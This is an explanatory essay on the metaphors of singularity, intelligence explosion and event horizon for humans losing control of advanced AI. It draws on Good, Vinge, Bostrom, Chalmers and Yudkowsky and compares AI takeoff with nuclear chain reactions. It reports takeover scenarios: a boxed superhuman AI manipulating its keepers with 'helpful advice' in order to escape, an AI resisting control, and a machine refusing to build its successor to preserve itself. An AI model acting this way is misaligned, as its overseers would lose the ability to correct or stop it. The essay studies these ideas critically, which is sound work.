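# Singularity, intelligence explosion and event horizon: metaphors for losing control of advanced AI, and their limits as models

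## What these metaphors claim and where they began

"Singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "event horizon" are metaphors for a moment when artificial intelligence (AI) would pass beyond human control. Writers on the future of AI took the first from mathematics and physics, the second from chain reactions and the third from black holes. All three suggest a line beyond which people can no longer steer the world, but people who use the terms disagree about what that line is. It might be the date when machines become more able than any person, the start of a period of very fast progress, the limit of what anyone can forecast, or the last day on which somebody could switch a system off. These could be decades apart, and some may never happen.

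Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems whose actions matter to them. The systems need not be very capable or intend harm. If mediocre software ran an electricity grid and nobody could stop or replace it, that would be loss of control on a small scale. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Many people expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research, with or without human help. If that process makes capability grow rapidly and feed on itself, the result is an intelligence explosion.

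Oversight is people's ability to judge, correct and stop what an AI system does. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model, so that people can explain its behaviour and not just observe it. Interpretability helps with oversight because it is hard to judge a decision without seeing the reasons for it, but people can stop a machine without understanding it. A threshold is a level of capability, or a moment, at which the situation changes in kind and not only in degree. Anyone who speaks of a singularity believes in at least one threshold, but whether any exist is disputed.

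### How a metaphor can serve as a model

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse argued in the 1960s that analogies play an important role in physics, and her analysis of them suits these metaphors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces some of her vocabulary to John Maynard Keynes, who wrote on probability in 1921. An analogy has a source, which people know fairly well, and a target, which they want to understand. The positive analogy consists of the features that source and target share. The negative analogy consists of the features that belong to only one of them. The neutral analogy consists of the remaining features of the source, which may or may not have a counterpart in the target.

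Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, pictured a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. Balls and molecules both move, collide and pass on momentum (positive), but only balls have a colour (negative). The neutral part was the most useful. James Clerk Maxwell worked out in 1860 that if molecules behave like colliding balls, the viscosity of a gas should not depend on its density. The result surprised him, but his own experiments later confirmed it. Taken just as literally, the same picture gave the wrong heat capacity for common gases such as oxygen, whose molecules, unlike smooth balls, can store energy by tumbling.

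Hesse also compared source and target in a two-column table. Each row shows a similarity between the two systems, and each column shows the connections, often causal, that hold one system together. Nothing, not even light, can escape from inside a black hole's event horizon. This is why an outside observer cannot see in and also why a traveller who has crossed cannot come back. Anyone who applies both features to AI needs an equivalent reason that links them, and it is not obvious that there is one, because people may be unable to predict what a system will do and still be able to switch it off.

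A wrong analogy can also last. For many years some physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched their spectra for musical harmonics, until quantum theory provided a different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse outcome, in which researchers entrench a misleading analogy by continuing to construct data that fit it. The physicists could check their analogy against spectra, but nobody has observed what happens after superintelligence, so a bad metaphor for it could survive a long time.

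### From Turing to von Neumann

The expectation that machines will take over is older than any of the three metaphors. Samuel Butler played with it in an 1863 article, "Darwin among the Machines", and in the novel *Erewhon* (1872). Alan Turing gave it a modern form in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. Turing supposed that thinking machines were possible and considered what would follow. Such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon outstrip human powers. Turing concluded that at some stage people would have to "expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel.

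Turing's passage includes loss of control, but very little else that later writers attached to the idea. He does not describe machines designing better machines or progress accelerating towards a date, and the phrase "at some stage" does not commit him to a sharp threshold.

The word "singularity" came from *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanisław Ulam's obituary memoir of the mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. He wrote that this seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and the remark is a single sentence in a long memoir. It does not mention thinking machines, although Ulam discusses von Neumann's work on computing and automata a few pages later.

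Both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" has an exact sense in their trade. Near such a point a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite; in any neighbourhood of the point, however small, it comes arbitrarily close to every value. A quantity that simply shoots up to infinity has a tamer kind of singularity, a pole. Nobody can tell from the memoir whether Ulam meant the phrase so strictly. But on the next page he compares von Neumann's way of forecasting politics to "analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where one first knows it, and a singularity is exactly what such an extension cannot pass through. If the echo was deliberate, the singularity of 1958 had to do with the failure of extrapolation, and infinite speed was beside the point. (Ulam adds that most of the forecasts von Neumann made about the Second World War were right,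 and that the calamity he expected soon after it did not happen.)

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report for policy makers, traces the futurists' use of "singularity" to black holes rather than mathematics. This is doubtful for Ulam's sentence, since physicists did not yet speak of black holes in 1958, but it fits later usage better. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that did most to spread it. Five years later, Vinge explained that he had borrowed the term, which describes a point where a simple, smooth description breaks down and a more complicated one is needed, from general relativity, and through it from mathematics. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and conceded that the word's greatest weakness was to suggest this.

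### Three claims that need not stand together

Most talk of AI crossing a line mixes three separate claims. The first is that AI capability will feed on itself and rise ever faster (runaway growth). The second is that people cannot foresee what happens once machines have surpassed them (unpredictability). The third is that after some point people cannot undo what has happened or take back control (irreversibility).

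The metaphors make it easier to treat runaway growth, unpredictability and irreversibility as one idea. In the simplest mathematical singularity, a quantity grows as x(t) = C/(T − t), where T is a fixed date and C is a constant. If C = 100 and time is measured in years, x is 10 when T is ten years away, 100 when it is one year away and about 36,500 when it is one day away. The formula has no value at T and doesn't predict what happens afterward, so it combines growth with unpredictability. An event horizon combines unpredictability with irreversibility but doesn't require growth, since the horizon of a black hole that takes in nothing stays where it is. An explosion is runaway and irreversible, since burned fuel can't be restored, but quarry engineers can predict explosions well enough to use them in their work.

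With AI, runaway growth, unpredictability and irreversibility can each occur without the other two. Growth alone would be runaway if automated research in a data centre doubled its output every month, along a curve anyone could plot, while the owners kept the power to halt it. A weak chess player facing a strong program deals only with unpredictability. The player cannot foresee the next move, but the program is not improving during the game and the player can leave. Irreversibility could occur alone if firms and ministries handed a few more decisions each year to ordinary, well-understood software and let go the staff who knew how to manage without it. There would be no runaway growth and the next year's handover would be easy to forecast, but eventually nobody could take the work back.

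*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model in which machines overtake people without any acceleration. Human intelligence stays at a constant level X, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises in a straight line, Y = a + bt, so the two cross at t = (X − a)/b. Following a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Sandberg adds the assumption that people notice differences near the human level much more keenly than differences far below it. If the ability they perceive grows as e^(a+bt), machines seem to stand still for years and then leap. People would report an explosion even though the underlying growth was steady. The model shows only that machines pass humans. It contains nothing about who can switch off whom, so a claim that humans lose control needs a separate argument.

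Because the claims are separate, an objection to one may not affect the others. Machines could escape control without any quantity reaching infinity. Progress could level off at a point well above anything humans can do. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

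### Earlier attempts to sort the meanings

Sandberg listed nine meanings of "technological singularity". One, the inflexion point, is the moment when progress is at its fastest and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people have in mind. Another, infinite progress in a finite time, has few defenders, if any. Some writers treat the singularity as an event, and others as a long process with no threshold to cross. Three broader classifications have had more influence, but they conflict with one another.

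The earliest came out of a 1998 exchange, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, in which the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and thirteen did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that "singularity" could mean at least three things: verticality (technological progress becomes extremely fast), superintelligence (minds greater than human ones come to exist), and unpredictability (nobody can know what follows). He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, there would be no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken. He granted that the question was purely verbal, but thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

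Bostrom had a more substantial objection to Unpredictability. If it means that nobody could know what will happen, and not just that nobody knows now, it would remove every reason to try to make the future go well, because nobody could connect an action now with a later result. In reply, Vinge described Verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Vinge, who popularised the term "singularity", therefore did not count runaway growth as part of its meaning, though many readers have taken it to be the whole meaning.

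A 2007 post by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, classifies arguments rather than definitions, unlike Bostrom's work. It describes three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The Accelerating Change school, that of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, starts from the idea that new technology helps produce more technology. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that minds greater than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future is therefore absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart, just as predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue requires playing at its level. The Intelligence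 Explosion school, which descends from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965, holds that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. Its strong claim is that this process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support each other but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, under which no prediction past that point is possible. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress should depart from the old trend once faster minds are doing the research. This is a good argument against treating the schools as one doctrine, but it does not show that any of them is false, and a person can hold all three core claims at once.

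Eden instead looked for what the accounts have in common. After several years of conferences and an edited volume on the subject, Eden concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This seems too narrow, because Sandberg's straight-line overtaking has superintelligence and a change of regime but no acceleration. Eden also discusses a view that omits a different element. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. He compares galaxies, living things and machines by the energy that flows through each unit of their mass, and argues that on a cosmic scale machine minds would matter no more than earlier steps towards complexity. He may well be right about that scale, but such a step could still take away humanity's control over its own affairs.

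Set against the three claims, the sortings line up like this:

| | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | Eden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway growth | Verticality | Accelerating Change, Intelligence Explosion | Acceleration |
| Unpredictability | Unpredictability | Event Horizon | Part of discontinuity |
| Irreversibility | No separate entry | No separate entry | Part of discontinuity |
| Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Assumed in two of the schools | Superintelligence |

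The idea of a point of no return bears most directly on a permanent loss of control, but it has the thinnest record of these claims. Despite its name, Yudkowsky's Event Horizon concerns only what people can foresee. Eden mentions a point of no return but treats it, along with the inability to see ahead, as part of discontinuity, just as the black hole metaphor combines the two. Bostrom came closest to treating it separately, in what he called the track hypothesis, which is outside his list of three. On this view, the future has a limited number of possible courses, each leading to the world that a particular set of values would favour, and once events enter one course they follow it to the end. The outcome would then be irreversible, but anyone who knew which values had won could predict it in outline. An observer outside a black hole could not predict what happens inside it in this way.

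## The explosion view: beyond a critical point, AI improves itself

In the explosion view, the critical point comes when AI is good enough at AI research to keep its own progress going. Before that point, progress depends on human researchers and slows if they stop. After it, each generation of machines would build a better one, and human abilities would soon fall far behind. Many who hold the view expect people to lose control at about the same time, but that is a further claim, and the paper that gave the view its standard form treated it separately.

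### The argument of 1965 and its proviso

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on early computers, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of an explosion in Good's writing back to 1959. Its best-known statement takes up one paragraph. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Spelled out, the argument runs:

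1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. It would do so, and so would its successors. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

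By definition, such a machine could out-design people. Whether anyone can build one is an empirical question, and most of the paper is about how to do so with artificial neural networks that learn by reinforcement. Good expected progress to continue past the human level without a pause. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of average human intelligence would be poor value, but thought that one costing about twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

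The weakest step in the argument is the explosion itself, which Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. A machine might design a better machine without designing a much better one, and a series of ever smaller improvements would not produce an explosion. The machine also has to be willing to design its successor. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job, and answers that it could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

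Good imagined a fast but finite explosion. A note to Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, defines "explosive" as far faster than any science has ever developed before. Medicine, for example, would make giant strides every month. Good guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978. Three years later he predicted, more vaguely, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. Both dates were wrong, but the argument concerns what happens once the machine exists, so a late arrival does not refute it.

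People who quote the paragraph usually leave out the proviso about docility, as an article in Gizmodo points out. The proviso makes control a separate premise, because nothing else in the argument implies that the machine will or won't be docile. It also requires the machine to tell people how to control it, so they would depend on its advice before they knew whether they could trust it. Because each machine would design the next, the docility would have to survive every redesign.

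Vinge quoted the proviso but thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence: such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Good was less gloomy, but not complacent. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good put the machine's value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain".

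### A stricter version, with its exits

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes Good's paragraph without the proviso and turns it into a formal argument. It has three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises then are:

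- *Equivalence*: there will be AI before long.
- *Extension*: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- *Amplification*: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so an explosion in this sense could take longer than a person's career.

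For equivalence, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that blind evolution has already produced human intelligence once. The case for extension depends on how the first AI is made. Some methods of producing human-level intelligence, such as having children or copying a brain, don't produce greater intelligence when people get better at them. But whoever writes a learning algorithm can probably improve it to make a more intelligent system. Chalmers calls this kind of improvable method "extendible" and expects that people will find one, even if the first AI is a copied brain.

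Amplification restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Suppose that the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some ratio, and that every machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio. If the ratio is 1.1, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a gain of 10 per cent led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it began. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

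Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that could rise by 10 per cent. Chalmers replies that the argument can do without it. All it requires is some ability, such as programming, that lets its possessor build systems with proportionately more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. An explosion then results from self-amplification, correlation and "manifestation", which means that the systems actually use their abilities to build successors. Each of these can fail:

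| What fails | How it would happen | Chalmers's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-amplification | Human minds are near the upper limit, or people cannot build anything smarter than themselves, or gains shrink with every generation | Shrinking gains are perhaps the most serious of these, but gains could also grow |
| Correlation | Machines become superb at building machines and little else | An open question, though enough abilities probably rise together |
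| Manifestation, through circumstances | War, an accident, or a shortage of energy or money | Disasters are possible; energy will probably last for many generations of AI+ |
| Manifestation, through motives | People or machines prefer not to build successors, or somebody prevents it | The likeliest way for an explosion not to happen |

In the most careful version of the explosion view, an explosion will happen if there are no defeaters, meaning things that keep intelligent systems from using their abilities. A human decision to stop the research would be a defeater. Chalmers doubted that this decision would be easy. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not prevent such research, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. AI systems might also prevent an explosion. A single AI+ that greatly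 valued building its successors might make an explosion inevitable if it came first, but if others already existed, they might hold it back.

The induction shows only that superintelligence would arrive eventually. To conclude that it would arrive "soon after", Chalmers also has to assume that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain, which would shorten every step. The argument therefore makes separate assumptions about how large each gain is and how long it takes, and the time may matter more for control.

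### Counting neutrons

The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction goes back to Turing (1950), the article that introduced the imitation game. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that a computing machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, an idea put into a machine produces a response that dies away, like the sound of a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared such a machine to an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) that is too small to sustain a reaction, so that a neutron entering it causes a disturbance that fades. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would grow until it destroyed the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical" and produce on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a smallish proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could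 be supercritical too.

In this picture, ideas multiply within one mind, and there are no generations of machines. Turing wanted only to show that a machine might do more than echo its instructions. He did not claim to have proved even that, and called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Suppose a pile contains 1,000 neutrons. If k is exactly 1, the number stays at 1,000. After one generation, there are 990 neutrons if k is 0.99 and 1,010 if k is 1.01. After 100 generations, there are about 366 in the first case and 2,705 in the second. After 1,000 generations, none are left in the first case and there are about 21 million in the second.

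Below the critical point, the pile responds more strongly to small disturbances the closer it is to criticality. One stray neutron gives rise to 1 + k + k² + … neutrons in all, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). That is 10 neutrons if k is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. The stronger response gives the people around the pile some warning.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes how Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction on 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the pile of uranium and graphite bricks would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers. Before adding the 57th, the team inserted rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. They then drew one rod out six inches at a time, and with each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. At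 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The count had grown about 16,000-fold, in a reaction the team had predicted and could stop.

Yudkowsky treats k as the return on investment when AI uses its ability to think to improve that ability. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each improvement makes the next one harder to find and life goes on much as before. If k is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", in which many AI systems add to a world economy that grows faster and faster, but no single system matters much. If k is far above 1, one system might vastly improve itself by rewriting its own software or acquiring more computers. This is the intelligence explosion proper, and Yudkowsky adds that whether it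 would be good or bad depends on the AI's goals.

The multiplication factor, k, is a way of posing the problem, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy. We can't learn from uranium what k is for AI research, or whether it would stay constant as the machines improved. But the comparison suggests what loss of control would require, which reactor engineers know a good deal about.

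### How operators control a chain reaction

To an engineer, a critical reactor is one that is working normally, with k equal to 1 and its power steady, though in ordinary speech "going critical" means that disaster is close. Operators routinely go past the kind of threshold Good described when they raise the power. They withdraw control rods until k is slightly above 1, let the reaction grow and then bring k back to 1.

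They can do this because some neutrons arrive late. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases more than 99 per cent of its neutrons almost at once. The rest come from fragments that first have to decay. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy handbook, puts the delayed share at 0.65 per cent and the half-lives of the fragments at between 0.23 and 55.7 seconds. This small share greatly raises the average time per neutron. *Reactor Operation Without Feedback Effects*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the example of 100,000 neutrons, of which 99,350 are prompt and last 0.0001 second each, while 650 are delayed and take 12.2 seconds each. The mean is 0.079 second, nearly 800 times the prompt figure.

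Suppose k is 1.001. Power then grows by a tenth of a per cent each round, so it takes about 1,000 rounds to grow by a factor of e, roughly 2.72. If a round lasts 0.0001 second, that takes 0.1 second. At that rate, a reactor at 1 megawatt would reach 22,000 megawatts within one second if nothing else intervened (Nio 2025, *Overview of Nuclear Reactor Physics and Kinetics*). With the delayed neutrons included, power first jumps by about 18 per cent in a fraction of a second, then takes 69 seconds to grow by a factor of e. The figure depends on how one averages the delays. BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV* gets 83 seconds with a cruder method, and the full equation, applied to the six groups of fragments in Nio's table, gives about 55. All three figures are around a minute, compared with a tenth of a second without the delayed neutrons for the same k.

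Growth becomes dangerous only at a higher level, where the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. Engineers call this prompt criticality, and for uranium-235 it lies at a k of about 1.0065. The MIT notes show the difference with a reactor that holds 10,000 neutrons. Raising k by half the delayed share gives 10,033 neutrons in the next generation, but only 9,968 of them are prompt, so the delayed neutrons limit how fast the reaction grows. Raising k by one and a half times the delayed share gives 10,098, of which 10,032 are prompt. The notes label the first case "supercritical" and the second "power runaway".

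Even prompt criticality is only a convenient mark on a continuous scale, and nothing dramatic happens to the neutrons there, according to *Stable Period Equation*, another page of the Energy Department's handbook. By Nio's simplified equation, power grows by a factor of e in about 13 seconds when the excess is half the delayed share, in just under half a second at prompt criticality, and in 0.03 second at one and a half times the share. The change is smooth but very steep, and a reactor that merely approaches prompt criticality is likely to suffer damage, according to the same handbook. Reactors can be designed to pass this point safely. Operators of TRIGA research reactors do so on purpose to produce a pulse, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. The special fuel becomes worse at sustaining the reaction as it heats up, which ends the pulse before anyone could intervene.

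A reactor can therefore pass the critical point and stay under control, as long as the reaction grows slowly enough for the people and instruments in charge to respond. The same could hold for AI. Suppose that every round of research makes AI systems 10 per cent better at research, so that their ability doubles in a little over seven rounds. If a round takes six months, because people have to build computers, train a model and test it, doubling takes more than three and a half years. If a round takes a day, doubling takes about a week. The critical point is the same in both cases, but a committee that met once a month would see growth of 1.6 per cent between meetings in the slow case and a factor of 17 in the fast one.

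Yudkowsky uses the engineers' term "prompt critical" for an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, without anyone first having to build a chip factory. In this analogy, building factories, running long experiments and getting human approval slow AI research as delayed neutrons slow a reactor's chain reaction. But these delays are less dependable than the half-life of a fission fragment, which a reactor's owner cannot shorten. People could choose to remove them, for example if a company in a race cuts its testing period or lets software approve its own changes.

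Uranium does nothing to resist a cadmium rod, but an AI might resist control, and this difference counts against the explosion view's critics as much as its supporters. As Yudkowsky notes, a heap of uranium bricks will not push the rod back out or rearrange itself so that the rod absorbs less, whereas an AI that pursued a goal might work around whatever stood in its way. Slow growth would then not guarantee control. But a system that accepted correction might stay under control even during fast growth, if automatic safeguards limited it as TRIGA fuel limits a chain reaction.

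### Takeoff, and the time it leaves

Most people now describe the speed of this change in terms from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015), in a review, found clearer and more rigorous than earlier work on the subject. Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Many people have since come to call a takeoff of several years slow. In Bostrom's terms, Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff" is fast, while the time limits in Chalmers's premises would allow a slow one.

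Bostrom also names a point within the takeoff, the crossover, after which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's work does. The crossover need not coincide with the critical point, because AI could do nine-tenths of the research and still depend on scarce human work for the rest, without which progress would fade. The crossover also doesn't amount to loss of control, since the owners of a system that does most of its own development may still be able to turn it off.

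How fast a takeoff happens determines how people can respond. In a slow one, Bostrom argued, governments could pass laws, found institutions and correct their mistakes. A moderate takeoff would allow some response but little time for study, so people would have to rely on existing plans and methods. In a fast one, there might be no time to deliberate, and the outcome would depend on earlier preparations. Similarly, the reactor's operators can keep its power within bounds while the reaction is slow, but they depend on the design of the core when it is fast.

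A correction also takes time to work after someone notices the problem. In an example from the MIT notes, an operator begins to reduce k after 50 seconds, but power keeps rising for another ten seconds because delayed neutrons from earlier fissions are still arriving. Operators therefore have to plan ahead, according to the notes. Similarly, AI would keep improving after a government ordered a halt to research if discoveries from the previous months were still being built into new systems.

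Fast growth also means larger jumps from one system to the next. People test a new model to learn how it behaves, and they judge its successor partly by the results. This works well if the successor is slightly more capable. But if a dozen rounds of improvement at 10 per cent each separate two tests, the second system is about three times as able as the first, and the old results may be a poor guide to it. Gaps could also open between rivals. Bostrom thought it unlikely that two independent projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, because even a lead of a few months would be longer than the takeoff. The leading project might then gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world, before the second one started its takeoff. In a takeoff that lasted decades, a lead of a few months would matter much less, and competitors and governments would have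 more chances to catch up or intervene.

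## The horizon view: a point beyond which people can neither see nor turn back

The horizon view holds that at some point people will no longer be able to see what comes next or to go back. This could happen whether machines take an afternoon or thirty years to surpass them, whereas in the explosion view the danger comes from a mechanism and its speed. Vernor Vinge gave the horizon view its best-known form. As he and others retold it, the image changed from the centre of a black hole to a wall, and then to the black hole's edge.

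### Vinge's wall

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, and the idea began as a problem he met in writing it. Early in his career he offered the editor John W. Campbell a story about a human with superhuman intelligence. Campbell rejected it with a note that said, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To put a cleverer person's best idea on the page, a novelist has to think of it first, whereas describing someone lifting a car doesn't require being able to lift one.

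The singularity first appeared in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Vinge predicted in the piece that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time at the center of a black ...". He thought this already troubled science-fiction writers, because anyone who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

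Ten years later, Vinge (1993) described writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future. Even interplanetary empires, not just galactic ones, now belonged to a posthuman age. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In the essay's abstract, he wrote that "the human era will be ended" shortly after.

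The same essay mentions rabbits, robins, chimpanzees, whales and a dog, but no goldfish, although ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* credits it with comparing people to goldfish. By 1998 Vinge's critics were quoting the goldfish comparison back to him, and he used it himself in a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

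Vinge tended to make stronger claims in interviews than in the essay. He told Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", and told Blaschke, in an interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, that the later world is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". But when Kelly offered him an imaginary return ticket through time, Vinge chose to go fifty years forward, an odd choice for someone who thinks that nobody could understand the world after the singularity. He reasoned that he would either see the singularity or find out why it had not happened, and would gain good information either way.

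Vinge's fiction follows the rule more strictly. In the stories of *Across Realtime* (1991), according to the Long Now Foundation, some characters spend part of history outside time in devices called "bobbles". Civilisation and the rest of humanity disappear while they are away, and the central mystery is what happened to everybody.

### Why a greater mind might defeat prediction

Forecasts of politics, markets and technology assume that people make the decisions and that people are about as clever as they have always been. If something cleverer starts to make the important decisions, forecasters can no longer rely on the assumptions their models depend on most. This is what Vinge meant by a point where "our old models must be discarded".

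The essay also distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, and Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce it. He suggested that if a dog's mind ran very fast, a thousand years of doggy living might not add up to one human insight. The claim about prediction depends on strong superhumanity, because enough people with enough time could retrace the thoughts of a mind that was merely fast.

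Vinge expected that parts of a strongly superhuman mind could merge, split and be copied, and could communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. Law, economics and ethics all depend on counting individuals. If the number of individuals changed from minute to minute, questions such as who owns a thing or who is to blame for an act might have no answer. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. This is a reason to expect such a world to be strange, but it doesn't show that nothing about it could be known.

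One passage in the essay fits badly with the image of a wall. Vinge recalled that when he began writing in the mid-1960s, it seemed easy to find ideas that would take decades to become common. By 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months, although he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. If that impression was right, the distance people can see ahead had been shrinking for about thirty years, and it could keep shrinking without anyone reaching a wall.

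Vinge's argument that people could not turn back is separate and more definite. K. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and using only results that people had examined. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being the prisoner, locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge thought that within a few of the prisoner's years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. He also argued that built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than one without them, and that competitors would build the more dangerous kind.

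Vinge also thought that nobody could halt the approach to the singularity. Even if every government feared the result, he argued, the economic, military and artistic advantages of automation were so great that a ban would only let somebody else get there first. He did think people could influence the outcome by choosing the initial conditions, just as something small can start an avalanche, though they might not know which nudge was the right one.

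The prison argument works only if the machine tries to escape and its keepers act on advice they cannot check. If both conditions hold, the argument links unpredictability to irreversibility, because keepers cannot block an escape route they cannot imagine. The link is much closer in a black hole.

### What an event horizon is

Vinge's 1983 phrase refers to the center of a black hole. ArtsJournal describes him as comparing the moment to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", but the singularity and the edge are different parts of a black hole, with different properties.

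A singularity is where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, stops working. Paths through space and time end there, and in the simplest black holes the curvature of space and time grows without limit. The physicist Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, wrote that at the singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down". Most physicists see singularities as a sign that the theory needs a successor.

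The event horizon lies further out, and general relativity works perfectly well there. For a black hole that does not rotate, it is a sphere of radius

r = 2GM/c²,

where M is the mass of the black hole, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. That comes to about three kilometres for every mass equal to the Sun's. Just outside, a rocket with enough thrust can still get away. Just inside, every path open to anything that cannot outrun light leads inwards and ends at the singularity. The surface works in one direction only. Light and matter can fall in, so a traveller inside can still see the stars, but no light from the traveller gets out.

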